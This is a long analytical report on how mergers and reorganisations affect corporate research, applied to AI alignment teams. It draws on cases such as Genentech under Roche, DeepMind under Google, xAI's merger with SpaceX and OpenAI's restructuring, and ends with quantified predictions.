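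The incentive applies only to research that a buyer will pay for. In Phillips and Zhdanov's data, purchases by companies from outside the industry had no significant effect on R&D, so small companies seem to be hoping for a sale to established firms in their own field. Phillips and Zhdanov give the example of Google, which bought the advertising companies Admob and Admeld for technology that extended its existing business. Founders who hope for such a sale have good reason to build something that fits an incumbent's products, but much less reason to do basic science, since Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that published research had stopped adding to the price of an acquired company by the late 1990s. The prospect of a sale probably increases the total amount of research and shifts it towards near-term work.

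### Genentech under Roche

Genentech, founded near San Francisco in 1976, was one of the first biotechnology companies. The Swiss drug maker Roche bought a majority of its shares in 1990, and in March 2009 agreed to pay $46.8 billion for the 44% it did not own. By then Genentech had produced the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin, and its scientists had unusual freedom to publish and to choose their own problems.

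When Roche first bid in 2008, it promised that Genentech's research and early development would operate as an independent centre within the group. It kept the promise, and Genentech Research and Early Development still has its own head and portfolio, alongside a separate Roche research organisation. Richard Scheller, who ran Genentech's research before the deal, stayed for more than five years after it. Genentech had set aside about $375 million to persuade staff to stay while the bid was pending.

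Roche had several reasons to leave the laboratory alone. It had owned most of Genentech for nearly two decades, so it knew what it was buying, and it already sold Genentech's drugs abroad. It was also under less pressure than most listed companies, because the founder's descendants held about half of the voting shares. Activist hedge funds like those that cut corporate science elsewhere could not have forced a change.

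Roche borrowed much of the purchase price and gave up the savings it could have made by merging the two research organisations. It saved mostly on sales, manufacturing and administration instead. It also tolerated long and expensive failures. In 2009 Genentech scientists described TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells. Genentech worked for more than a decade on a drug to block it, which then failed in a series of late-stage trials.

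Some of the cuts fell on Roche's own scientists. Roche closed its research site in Palo Alto as part of the reorganisation, and in 2012 it announced that it would close its site at Nutley, New Jersey, with the loss of about 1,000 jobs. Anyone following only the acquired company's laboratories would miss these cuts. We can't attribute all of the Nutley closure to the merger, because Roche had other reasons to shrink by 2012, including the failure of a major heart drug.

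The drugs that Genentech launched soon after 2009, such as Perjeta in 2012, are weak evidence that its long-horizon research survived, because work on them began long before the purchase. The continued work on TIGIT is better evidence, because most of the spending came after the purchase. But protection was not permanent, and in 2024 Genentech closed its separate cancer immunology department and moved the work into the rest of its cancer research.

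### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general artificial intelligence. It had almost no revenue when Google bought it in 2014, for $400 million according to Smith (2023) in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*. Smith reports that for most of the next nine years it operated largely independently, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to do open-ended research on subjects from protein folding to safety. One former employee told Smith that DeepMind "bought academia". In 2022 it produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers.

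DeepMind lost about £300 million in 2017 and about £470 million in each of the next two years, according to its accounts, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Smith reports that DeepMind has been profitable since 2020, but much of its revenue came from selling services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet could make DeepMind profitable by paying it more, so the profits don't show whether the research had started to pay for itself.

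Alphabet could easily afford DeepMind's losses. In 2019 it spent about $26 billion on R&D, and DeepMind lost about 2% of that amount. Google's founders also controlled a majority of shareholder votes. DeepMind had early successes that anyone could understand. Its Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and that year Google said a DeepMind system had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods.

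*Why did Google Brain exist?* (Modern Descartes, 2023), by a former researcher at Google's other AI laboratory, suggests further motives for funding research. Famous researchers helped Google recruit thousands of less famous ones, whom it could redeploy if a rival surprised it. Publishing was also profitable, because Google was one of the few companies that could put an advance in AI in front of a billion users. If open research costing 20 made the whole market grow by 100, Google's 30% share would bring it 30. This reasoning weakens once a rival can use the results on the same scale, which the essay argues happened when OpenAI allied with Microsoft. On this account, weak competition protected the research as much as any promise did.

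The promises Google made when it bought DeepMind were a weaker safeguard. DeepMind's founders obtained a commitment to an ethics board, but Google never published the names of its members. The founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Once hospitals were using a product from DeepMind's health team, Google moved the team into its own health division. DeepMind's independence therefore lasted as long as Google wanted it to, and ended in April 2023, when Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain.

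A rich parent company is not enough for acquired research to survive. In late 2013, weeks before it bought DeepMind, Google acquired Boston Dynamics and several other robotics companies, whose research was also years from making money. Andy Rubin, the executive behind those purchases, left Google in 2014, and Alphabet agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017. DeepMind had the same owner, but it kept its founder in charge and had public successes.

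### Which conditions seem to protect research?

Genentech and DeepMind are famous because their research survived, so they are as unrepresentative as the famous closures. The conditions for survival inferred from these two cases alone are guesses about why the research survived.

| Condition | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The parent gives access to a larger market | Study: Guadalupe and colleagues | Measures the adoption of new technology, not research |
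| The purchase happens in a slump | Study: Garcia-Vega and colleagues | Research shrinks less but doesn't grow |
| An industrial company rescues a bankrupt one | Study: Baghai and colleagues | The comparison is with other bankruptcies |
| The parent relieves a shortage of money | Study: Erel and colleagues | Covers investment in general, and only targets that stayed separate |
| The buyer knows the target's technology well | Study of diabetes drugs | Only 13 projects, and other studies find that overlap does harm |
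| The two companies' scientists work together | Studies of inventors | Managers may choose the strongest people for joint teams |
| The laboratory keeps its own leaders and budget | Cases only | Isolation may also make research less useful to the parent |
| Early successes impress the parent | Cases only | Successful laboratories might have survived anyway |
| The parent's controlling owners are patient | Cases only, though hedge fund campaigns point the same way | Patience can end when competition arrives |
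| The buyer makes promises at the sale | Cases only | Roche kept its main promise, while DeepMind's founders never won legal independence |

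## What do these findings predict for alignment research?

The usual worry about mergers applies to some kinds of alignment research much more than others. The worry is that a new owner will cut the research because it pays off late, if ever, and brings in little money, just as buyers of other companies stopped paying for published science.

### How much of it pays off late?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment technique that quickly became commercially useful. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also turned models that only continued text into the assistants AI companies now sell, which do what users ask. In debate, another alignment technique, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments to help a person judge a question too hard to settle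 unaided. Debate may one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it does little for today's products.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas. For each area, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

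| Area of research | Papers | Would a company have reason to pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human judgements in training | 31 | Yes, it makes models more useful, though methods such as debate need years of work |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | 19 | Partly, because it attracts researchers, but customers rarely notice it |
| Robustness to unusual situations and attacks | 10 | Yes, because customers need reliability |
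| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Yes, because regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, because reliable answers sell |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, because most of the danger comes from future systems |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some, because it also helps with privacy law |
| New designs that are safer from the start | 2 | Little, because they are too speculative for current products |
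| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | Little, because they may alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Some, but it is hard to say whose fault a failure is |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond allowing wider use of such models |

Only 6 of the 80 papers were on power-seeking, safer designs or deliberately misaligned models, which companies had little reason to fund. The true share of long-horizon work was probably higher, since the papers on human judgements include work on debate and similar methods. Companies also leave some research unpublished, and a paper on defending a model can help people attack it.

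Delaney and colleagues' analysis leaves out the values of a company's leaders and staff, which can matter a great deal. They expected companies to avoid work on deliberately misaligned models but thought Anthropic might continue, and it did. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 378 publications and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. A reader replied that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and listed 15 of its posts, including work on a deliberately misaligned model. Research that goes against a company's commercial interest depends on people who believe in it, and a merger can replace those people.

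A wider survey suggests that commercial pressure has favoured alignment over other safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability papers made up about 15% of the companies' total and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while their work on bias declined. Strauss and colleagues count training models to follow instructions as alignment, which helps explain the shift towards it. They report that companies increasingly keep findings internal and that research teams work more closely with product teams.

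Few people do alignment research. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The counts range from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. Olson's estimate is rough, and Mentat points out that it leaves "safety" undefined. It may include staff who moderate content or write policy, so the number of alignment researchers is probably smaller.

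A buyer would save little on salaries by dismissing such a small group. Computing power is probably more contested, because an experiment on a large model uses chips that could be training or running a product. Finke reports hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that it had become harder to get resources and permission to publish. A company could therefore restrict alignment research without dismissing anyone, and the restriction would not appear in a headcount.

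### Do AI agents shorten the horizon?

AI agents now do some alignment research in days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a description of it. After another model checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again.

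Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours working on their own method. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human method, after about six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960. Hiring one researcher for eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

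The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise a method after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, the agents' methods worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An earlier experiment gives more reason for caution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The agents recovered 97% of the performance otherwise lost to weak guidance, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The agents' work cost about $18,000. When Anthropic tried their best method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

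If agents can do this work reliably, the horizon argument is much weaker. An owner who demands a higher return has much less reason to cut work that pays off within a year than work that takes 15 years to pay off. Stopping a $960 experiment also saves almost nothing.

But both experiments used problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, have no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that these problems are central to alignment. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, testing it and trying again, but they can't check whether a powerful model is safe by releasing it to see if it does something catastrophic. They have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and combine many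 pieces that may share the same mistake.

Agents are not yet good at this sort of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The test is small, so the model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, but the result doesn't suggest that a company could let agents choose what to work on.

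Agents have therefore sped up work that was already quick, but the slow part still depends on a few people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) identifies human researchers as the bottleneck, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If a merger drove away the people with the best judgement, the agents would keep producing results, and outsiders counting papers or experiments might see no decline.

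### Which mechanisms carry over?

Killer acquisitions are the mechanism least likely to apply to alignment research. An alignment method takes no sales from the buyer's products, so the replacement effect gives the buyer no reason to stop the work. The buyer can use the method in its own models and, because it has more customers, may gain more from it than the target could.

A company might still want to stop research with unwelcome results. For example, a developer could end bad publicity by buying an independent company that tests AI models and publishes the failures it finds. The developer would also have a legal motive because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a company that knows about a danger is easier to sue. An alignment team could also suffer if a developer bought its employer to stop a competing model. These possibilities concern a few unusual deals.

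Merging duplicate teams is a more ordinary risk. If two developers each have an interpretability team, a merged company has an obvious reason to put them under one manager and fund one plan. As with duplicate drug laboratories, combining the teams does harm mainly when success is unlikely. Suppose a team's chance of solving a problem is 10% and grows with the square root of its budget. Two independent teams have a 19% chance that at least one succeeds, while one team with both budgets has a 14% chance of success.

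Separate teams also check each other's work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a pilot exercise that evaluated each other's models for alignment. If two independent reviews each miss a fatal flaw 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a merged company that does one review. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research makes errors more alike because the agents share training and data. A merger that put two companies' research onto one family of models would make this worse.

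Staff departures are the mechanism that carries over most directly to alignment research, because they don't depend on the two companies selling competing products. In a submission published by the UK government, Ornaghi argues that disruption and departures can reduce innovation even where the companies overlap little. Alignment teams are small, and much of what they know concerns one company's models. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff who joined for that reason have more cause than most to leave an owner who doesn't share it, much as staff from entrepreneurial start-ups tended to leave less entrepreneurial buyers.

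It is less clear whether they would carry on elsewhere. Universities and non-profit organisations also do alignment research, but only a few companies have the largest models. He and Xue's study of inventors suggests that specialists with few other employers to move to stay after a merger but produce less.

Pressure from owners probably affects alignment research too, though it threatens different work. Hedge fund campaigns reduced published science but not patents, and owners of an AI company would presumably welcome alignment work that improves the product. They would have less patience with work on future systems, or with anything that delays a release. This pressure can arise without a merger. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic, now a public company worth $1 trillion, is losing allies who helped to build it. A merger matters mainly when it brings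 in less patient owners or adds debt.

### Could fewer companies be safer?

Mergers could also increase alignment research. A merged company keeps the benefits that each company's research would have given the other, so it may pay for an alignment method that neither company would have funded alone.

The argument is weaker for alignment than for drugs, because a developer may want its rivals to use its safety methods. A serious accident at one company could bring regulation or public anger on all of them. Companies can also share the cost of research without merging. Ornaghi suggests asking merging companies why a licence or a research partnership wouldn't bring the same benefits. AI developers already have a body for cooperating on safety, the Frontier Model Forum.

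A more important argument is about speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s finishes first. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

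Suppose everyone knows who is ahead. If the leader chooses s, the follower can catch up only by taking fewer precautions, at s minus the leader's lead. It gives up when winning that way is worth no more than letting the leader win:

s − lead = (1 − e) × s

This gives s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead and when the teams dislike each other less.

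The effect of a merger therefore depends on which companies merge. In an invented example, three companies have capabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and e is 0.5.

| Merger | Lead of the first company | Chance that its system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 40% |
| The first company buys the second and stays at 0.7 | 0.3 | 60% |
| The second and third merge and reach 0.65 | 0.05 | 10% |

A merger between followers makes the race more dangerous by bringing them closer to the leader, but it also reduces the number of companies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that extra teams tend to increase the danger, partly because the gap between the top two is usually smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities fall at random within a range, the average gap is a sixth of the range with five companies and a fifth with four, so removing one company helps a little.

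In the model, safety means going slower. It doesn't include alignment teams making discoveries, so it can't show what happens if a merger gives the leader more time but drives away the people who would know how to use it. DeepMind's history offers some support for the race argument, since Google left it largely independent while competition was weak and merged it with Google Brain once a strong rival had appeared. But that is one case, and Google made many other changes at the time. The race argument is a reason to expect a leader that gains a long lead to be more cautious, but only a weak reason to expect more alignment research.

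### A team of 100

As a rough calculation, suppose a buyer acquires an alignment team of 100 who would have produced one unit of research each without the deal. At the lowest rates Ornaghi and Cassi estimate for drug inventors, an extra 7.6 people would stop doing research and an extra 12.2 would move to another employer, leaving 80.2.

Those who stay produce 11% less than before, which leaves the company with 71.4 of its original 100 units. Those who move produce 30% less, which gives their new employers 8.5 units. The company has therefore lost 28.6 units and the field 20.1. The table repeats the calculation with Ornaghi and Cassi's highest rates and with the departure rates from two other studies. Every row uses the 11% loss for those who stay. For those who move, every row uses the 30% loss except the last, which uses the gain of about 4% that Wang found.

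| Rates used | Stay | Move | Stop | Lost to the company | Lost to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug inventors, lowest | 80.2 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Drug inventors, highest | 63.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 43% | 30% |
| Biotechnology inventors (Verginer and Riccaboni) | 86.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 23% | 18% |
| Inventors in many industries (Wang) | 95 | 5 | 0 | 15% | 10% |

If the field lost the work of 20 to 30 people, that would equal 5% to 8% of Olson's 373 safety staff. Adding the rates together is slightly wrong because Ornaghi and Cassi measured moves only among inventors who patented again, but correcting for this would change the totals by only a percentage point or two.

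The productivity figures matter more. Measured over only the five years after the deal, productivity losses are larger, at 23% for those who stayed and 59% for those who moved. With these losses and Ornaghi and Cassi's departure rates, the company would lose 38% to 51% and the field 33% to 43%. These are the better figures for the first five years if the deal caused the whole gap.

The calculation also assumes that alignment research behaves like patenting. Some of the fall in patents may reflect a change in what companies chose to file, which would make the real loss smaller. Alignment researchers don't need to build a chemistry laboratory after a move, so they may recover sooner if their new employer gives them enough computing power. Drug inventors who stayed had nearly caught up by the fourth and fifth years, but an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

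Another assumption is that everyone who stays keeps doing alignment research. A drug inventor reassigned to a different disease still files patents, but an alignment researcher reassigned to a product team stops doing alignment research. If the buyer in the first row of the table reassigned 20 of the 80 people who stayed, the company's loss of alignment research would rise from 29% to 46%, and the field's from 20% to 38%.

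The buyer's purpose may also differ. Ornaghi and Cassi note that drug companies seldom buy a company to get its scientists, while AI developers often do. A buyer who wants the people will pay to keep them and have them work with its own staff. Drug inventors who worked with the buyer's scientists lost only about 2% of their output, and according to ProMarket, 57% of the patents filed by inventors who stayed were joint work with the buyer's scientists. If everyone who stayed lost only 2%, the company's loss would fall to between 21% and 38%. But the inventors who worked with the buyer's scientists were already more productive, and Kim found that technology start-ups' staff left at a high rate even when the buyer probably wanted them.

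The calculation leaves out the buyer's own alignment researchers, who may lose their jobs or budget when another team arrives, as Roche's scientists did after Roche bought the rest of Genentech. It also gives all research equal weight, although losing someone who chooses the right problems may do far more harm than losing someone who runs experiments that agents can now do.

### Predictions

These predictions apply to companies that train large AI models, and to alignment research companies that become part of one. A "change of control" means a merger, acquisition or reorganisation that puts an alignment team under new senior managers. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely the prediction is to hold in most relevant cases.

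1. In the two years after a change of control, an alignment team will lose a share of its members at least 10 percentage points higher than in the two years before. Public career profiles would show this. Confidence: 70%.
2. In the same two years, the company will cut work on future systems more than work on current models. Equal cuts, or larger cuts to work on current models, would disprove this. Confidence: 75%.
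3. The company's total R&D spending will rise over those two years even if its alignment research shrinks. Confidence: 90%.
4. When two companies that both have alignment teams merge, the merged company will have fewer separate alignment programmes two years later than the two had together. Confidence: 70%.
5. At least half of the people who leave an alignment team after a change of control will be doing alignment or other AI safety research elsewhere a year later. In the drug figures, 52% to 62% of the extra leavers carried on inventing. Confidence: 65%.
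6. By the end of 2030, no court record, regulator's finding or leaked document will show that a developer bought a company mainly to stop its alignment research. Confidence: 90%.
7. More alignment teams will close or lose their leaders after reorganisations without a merger than after mergers. Mergers between developers are rare, and corporate laboratories often closed after a change of chief executive. Confidence: 80%.
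8. When a developer buys a company whose safety tools it can use in its own products, the acquired team will keep at least as many staff for two years but publish less. Confidence: 60%.
9. If one leading developer buys another, the merged company will spend longer testing its next major model before release than either company spent on its last one. This is the clearest test of the race argument. Confidence: 30%.

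## What has happened to such research at AI companies that merged or reorganised?

Two mergers since 2023 have put the safety staff of a leading AI developer into a new organisation. Google combined its two large AI laboratories in April 2023, and the rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Neither merger brought in a new owner, because Alphabet already owned both of Google's laboratories and Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI. These cases can therefore show what happens when a company combines teams, changes managers or moves money, but not what an impatient buyer would do. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams during the same years without a merger, so it is a rough comparison.

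### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google merged the laboratories to move faster. Hassabis wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, his note to staff as head of the combined laboratory, that building capable AI safely and responsibly required greater speed and simpler decisions. He also promised close work with Google's product groups. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I* that some of this shift came before the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", investments with less immediate impact, and treat it as a corporate cost, because other Alphabet businesses were using its technology. Google employees were also complaining by then that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

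A year after the merger, Google's chief executive, Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams that built large models would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind. He wanted the work that needed the most computing power in one place. An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind therefore works close to the company's largest models but competes for chips with the people who train them. Google doesn't publish how much computing power its safety researchers get.

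Publishing became harder at DeepMind within two years of its merger with Google Brain. In April 2025 seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

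The embargo probably does less damage than the vetting. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 papers a year at a steady rate, and a six-month embargo begins to apply to half of them. In the first year, 25 papers slip into the next year and outsiders count 75. In the second year they count 100 again, although the embargoed papers still appear six months late. If reviewers also reject ten papers a year, those ten never appear. Anyone who counted papers only in the first year would mistake the delayed papers for lost ones.

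Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Much safety research consists of finding weaknesses in models, so withholding such findings could affect it more than most other research. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

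The merger probably did not cause the new rules. Their reported purpose was to stop competitors from using DeepMind's research, and Google would have had that motive even if it had kept two separate laboratories. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies in general were keeping more findings internal.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. Fortune (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later it still had not appeared. OpenAI, which hadn't merged with anyone, also published its safety report on a model called Deep Research weeks after releasing it.

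### The responsibility team moves in and out

In the same 2024 reorganisation, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 news came that Google was doing nearly the opposite, moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports concern about the team's access.

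The transfer changes who the team reports to, but all 90 people could keep their jobs, so headcounts would show no difference. One argument for the move is that a team that can delay a launch may judge more freely if it doesn't answer to the people launching the model. But global affairs has its own reasons to prefer good news about Google's models. Pichai's argument from 2024 also counts against the move, since a team that benefits from sitting close to the models should lose something by leaving. Access is the easiest part to check. If the team still sees new models as early as before and can still run its own tests on them, the transfer may have done little harm.

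The team's reported work is closer to testing before release than to long-horizon alignment research, so its transfer is weak evidence about the latter.

The transfer followed a change in DeepMind's leadership, which Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over running it day to day. On the same day, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest. Microsoft and DuPont also cut their central laboratories soon after a new chief executive arrived. A founder had run DeepMind for 16 years, which was one of the conditions that seemed to protect its research.

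### Did researchers leave because of the merger?

The best data on departures come from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports from these data that in the second quarter of 2023, just after the merger, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one.

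The ratio of hires to departures falls when hiring slows as well as when more people leave, so this drop need not mean a sixfold rise in departures. A laboratory of 1,000 people that hires 240 and loses 20 in a year has a ratio of 12. The ratio would fall to 2 if the laboratory hired 120 and lost 60, or if it hired 40 and still lost 20. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year on average from 2022. To keep growing that fast with a ratio of 2, it would have to lose more than a quarter of its staff every year. That seems too high, so DeepMind has probably slowed its hiring as well as losing more people.

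The timing doesn't fit a merger effect well either. The losses among acquired drug inventors came mostly in the first three years, while DeepMind's best-known departures came later. In June 2026, more than three years after the merger, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Current and former staff gave Nolan reasons including rivals' pay offers, frustration over Google's place in the race, low morale, and the prospect of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Only some of these reasons could be related to the merger.

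One former engineer said that people who had joined an AI research laboratory before 2023 "were asked to build products for Google". We would expect this if the merger, or the competition behind it, had pushed long-horizon work aside. The AlphaFold team is a test of this. Of the 29 authors on the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left, which is about 11% of the remaining authors a year and isn't a remarkable rate. A bigger change may be that DeepMind reassigned most of the authors within a year, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Some went to projects connected to Gemini, Google's main AI model, but others went to genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, which are unlikely to lead quickly to products. Zeki also found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. Long-horizon research at DeepMind hasn't disappeared, but it seems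 to have narrowed to subjects its managers chose.

None of these figures is specific to alignment researchers. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which does a lot of alignment research, but Zeki's data don't include what they work on there.

### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX and xAI did not compete, so their merger created no duplicate laboratories to close. The merger offered xAI money. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports that Musk presented it as part of a plan for data centres in orbit, while sceptics pointed out that it would help pay for xAI's chips and electricity. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI*).

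xAI had lost most of its known safety leaders before the merger. Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training, Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's behaviour, all left within a few weeks. The blog post Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* places their departures shortly before users of X, Musk's social network, began using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without consent. That happened in late 2025. None of the three gave a reason. In a farewell message, Mu listed his team's work, which included xAI's first risk management framework and its first model cards.

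There were complaints before that. Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI, alleging that it wrongfully fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's claim that the company fired him before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

In February 2026 two former xAI employees described the state of safety work there to The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a source who had left earlier in the year and called safety a "dead org" at xAI. If that person left in January, the description applies to xAI before the merger. Musk gave a different account, saying that xAI had parted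 with some people to "improve speed of execution" and that safety was everybody's job, not a separate department's.

Musk's view is reasonable for some kinds of safety. An engineer who builds an image generator is well placed to stop it from producing illegal images, and a separate department without power over the product might achieve little. His view is much less reasonable for research on how to supervise future systems, because no product engineer needs the answer this year. If xAI has no team for that research, probably nobody there is doing it.

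The one clear loss after the merger was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety. He announced his departure within days of it, a day after another founder, Tony Wu. But the other four founders who had left by then did so before the merger, the first in 2024. The merger may still have made it easier to leave. The Decoder reports that several of those who left were using money from it to start companies, much as staff at acquired start-ups often leave once they can sell their shares.

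Any further loss is hard to measure because, by Olson's count, xAI had only two or three full-time safety staff in 2026, and a team that small can halve when one person resigns. Some safety work did continue. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports safety improvements in a model released that September. This is alignment work on a current product, which a company has reason to keep.

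The merger doesn't seem to have secured xAI's computing power. SpaceX agreed to sell a significant part of its chip capacity to Anthropic. A letter described by Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the deal leaves it unclear whether xAI is still trying to compete at the frontier. It asks SpaceX to tell investors and, if xAI is still competing, to publish a plan for safety and governance. The sale might help alignment research as a whole, because Anthropic employs far more alignment researchers than xAI. But companies usually buy chip capacity to train and run their products, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this capacity will go to safety.

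In November 2026, nine months after the merger, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They made up most of the team and outnumbered xAI's entire safety staff many times over. Because SpaceX also cut a product team, the loss of xAI's safety staff may reflect a general willingness to shut things down quickly rather than a choice of products over research.

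### OpenAI without a merger

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive whose title became vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

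This changed who reports to whom, as happened at Google. Putting safety under research could help if it gives safety staff earlier access to new models and a senior advocate. But it could also leave one executive to weigh a safety delay against a research deadline, with nobody of equal rank to challenge the decision.

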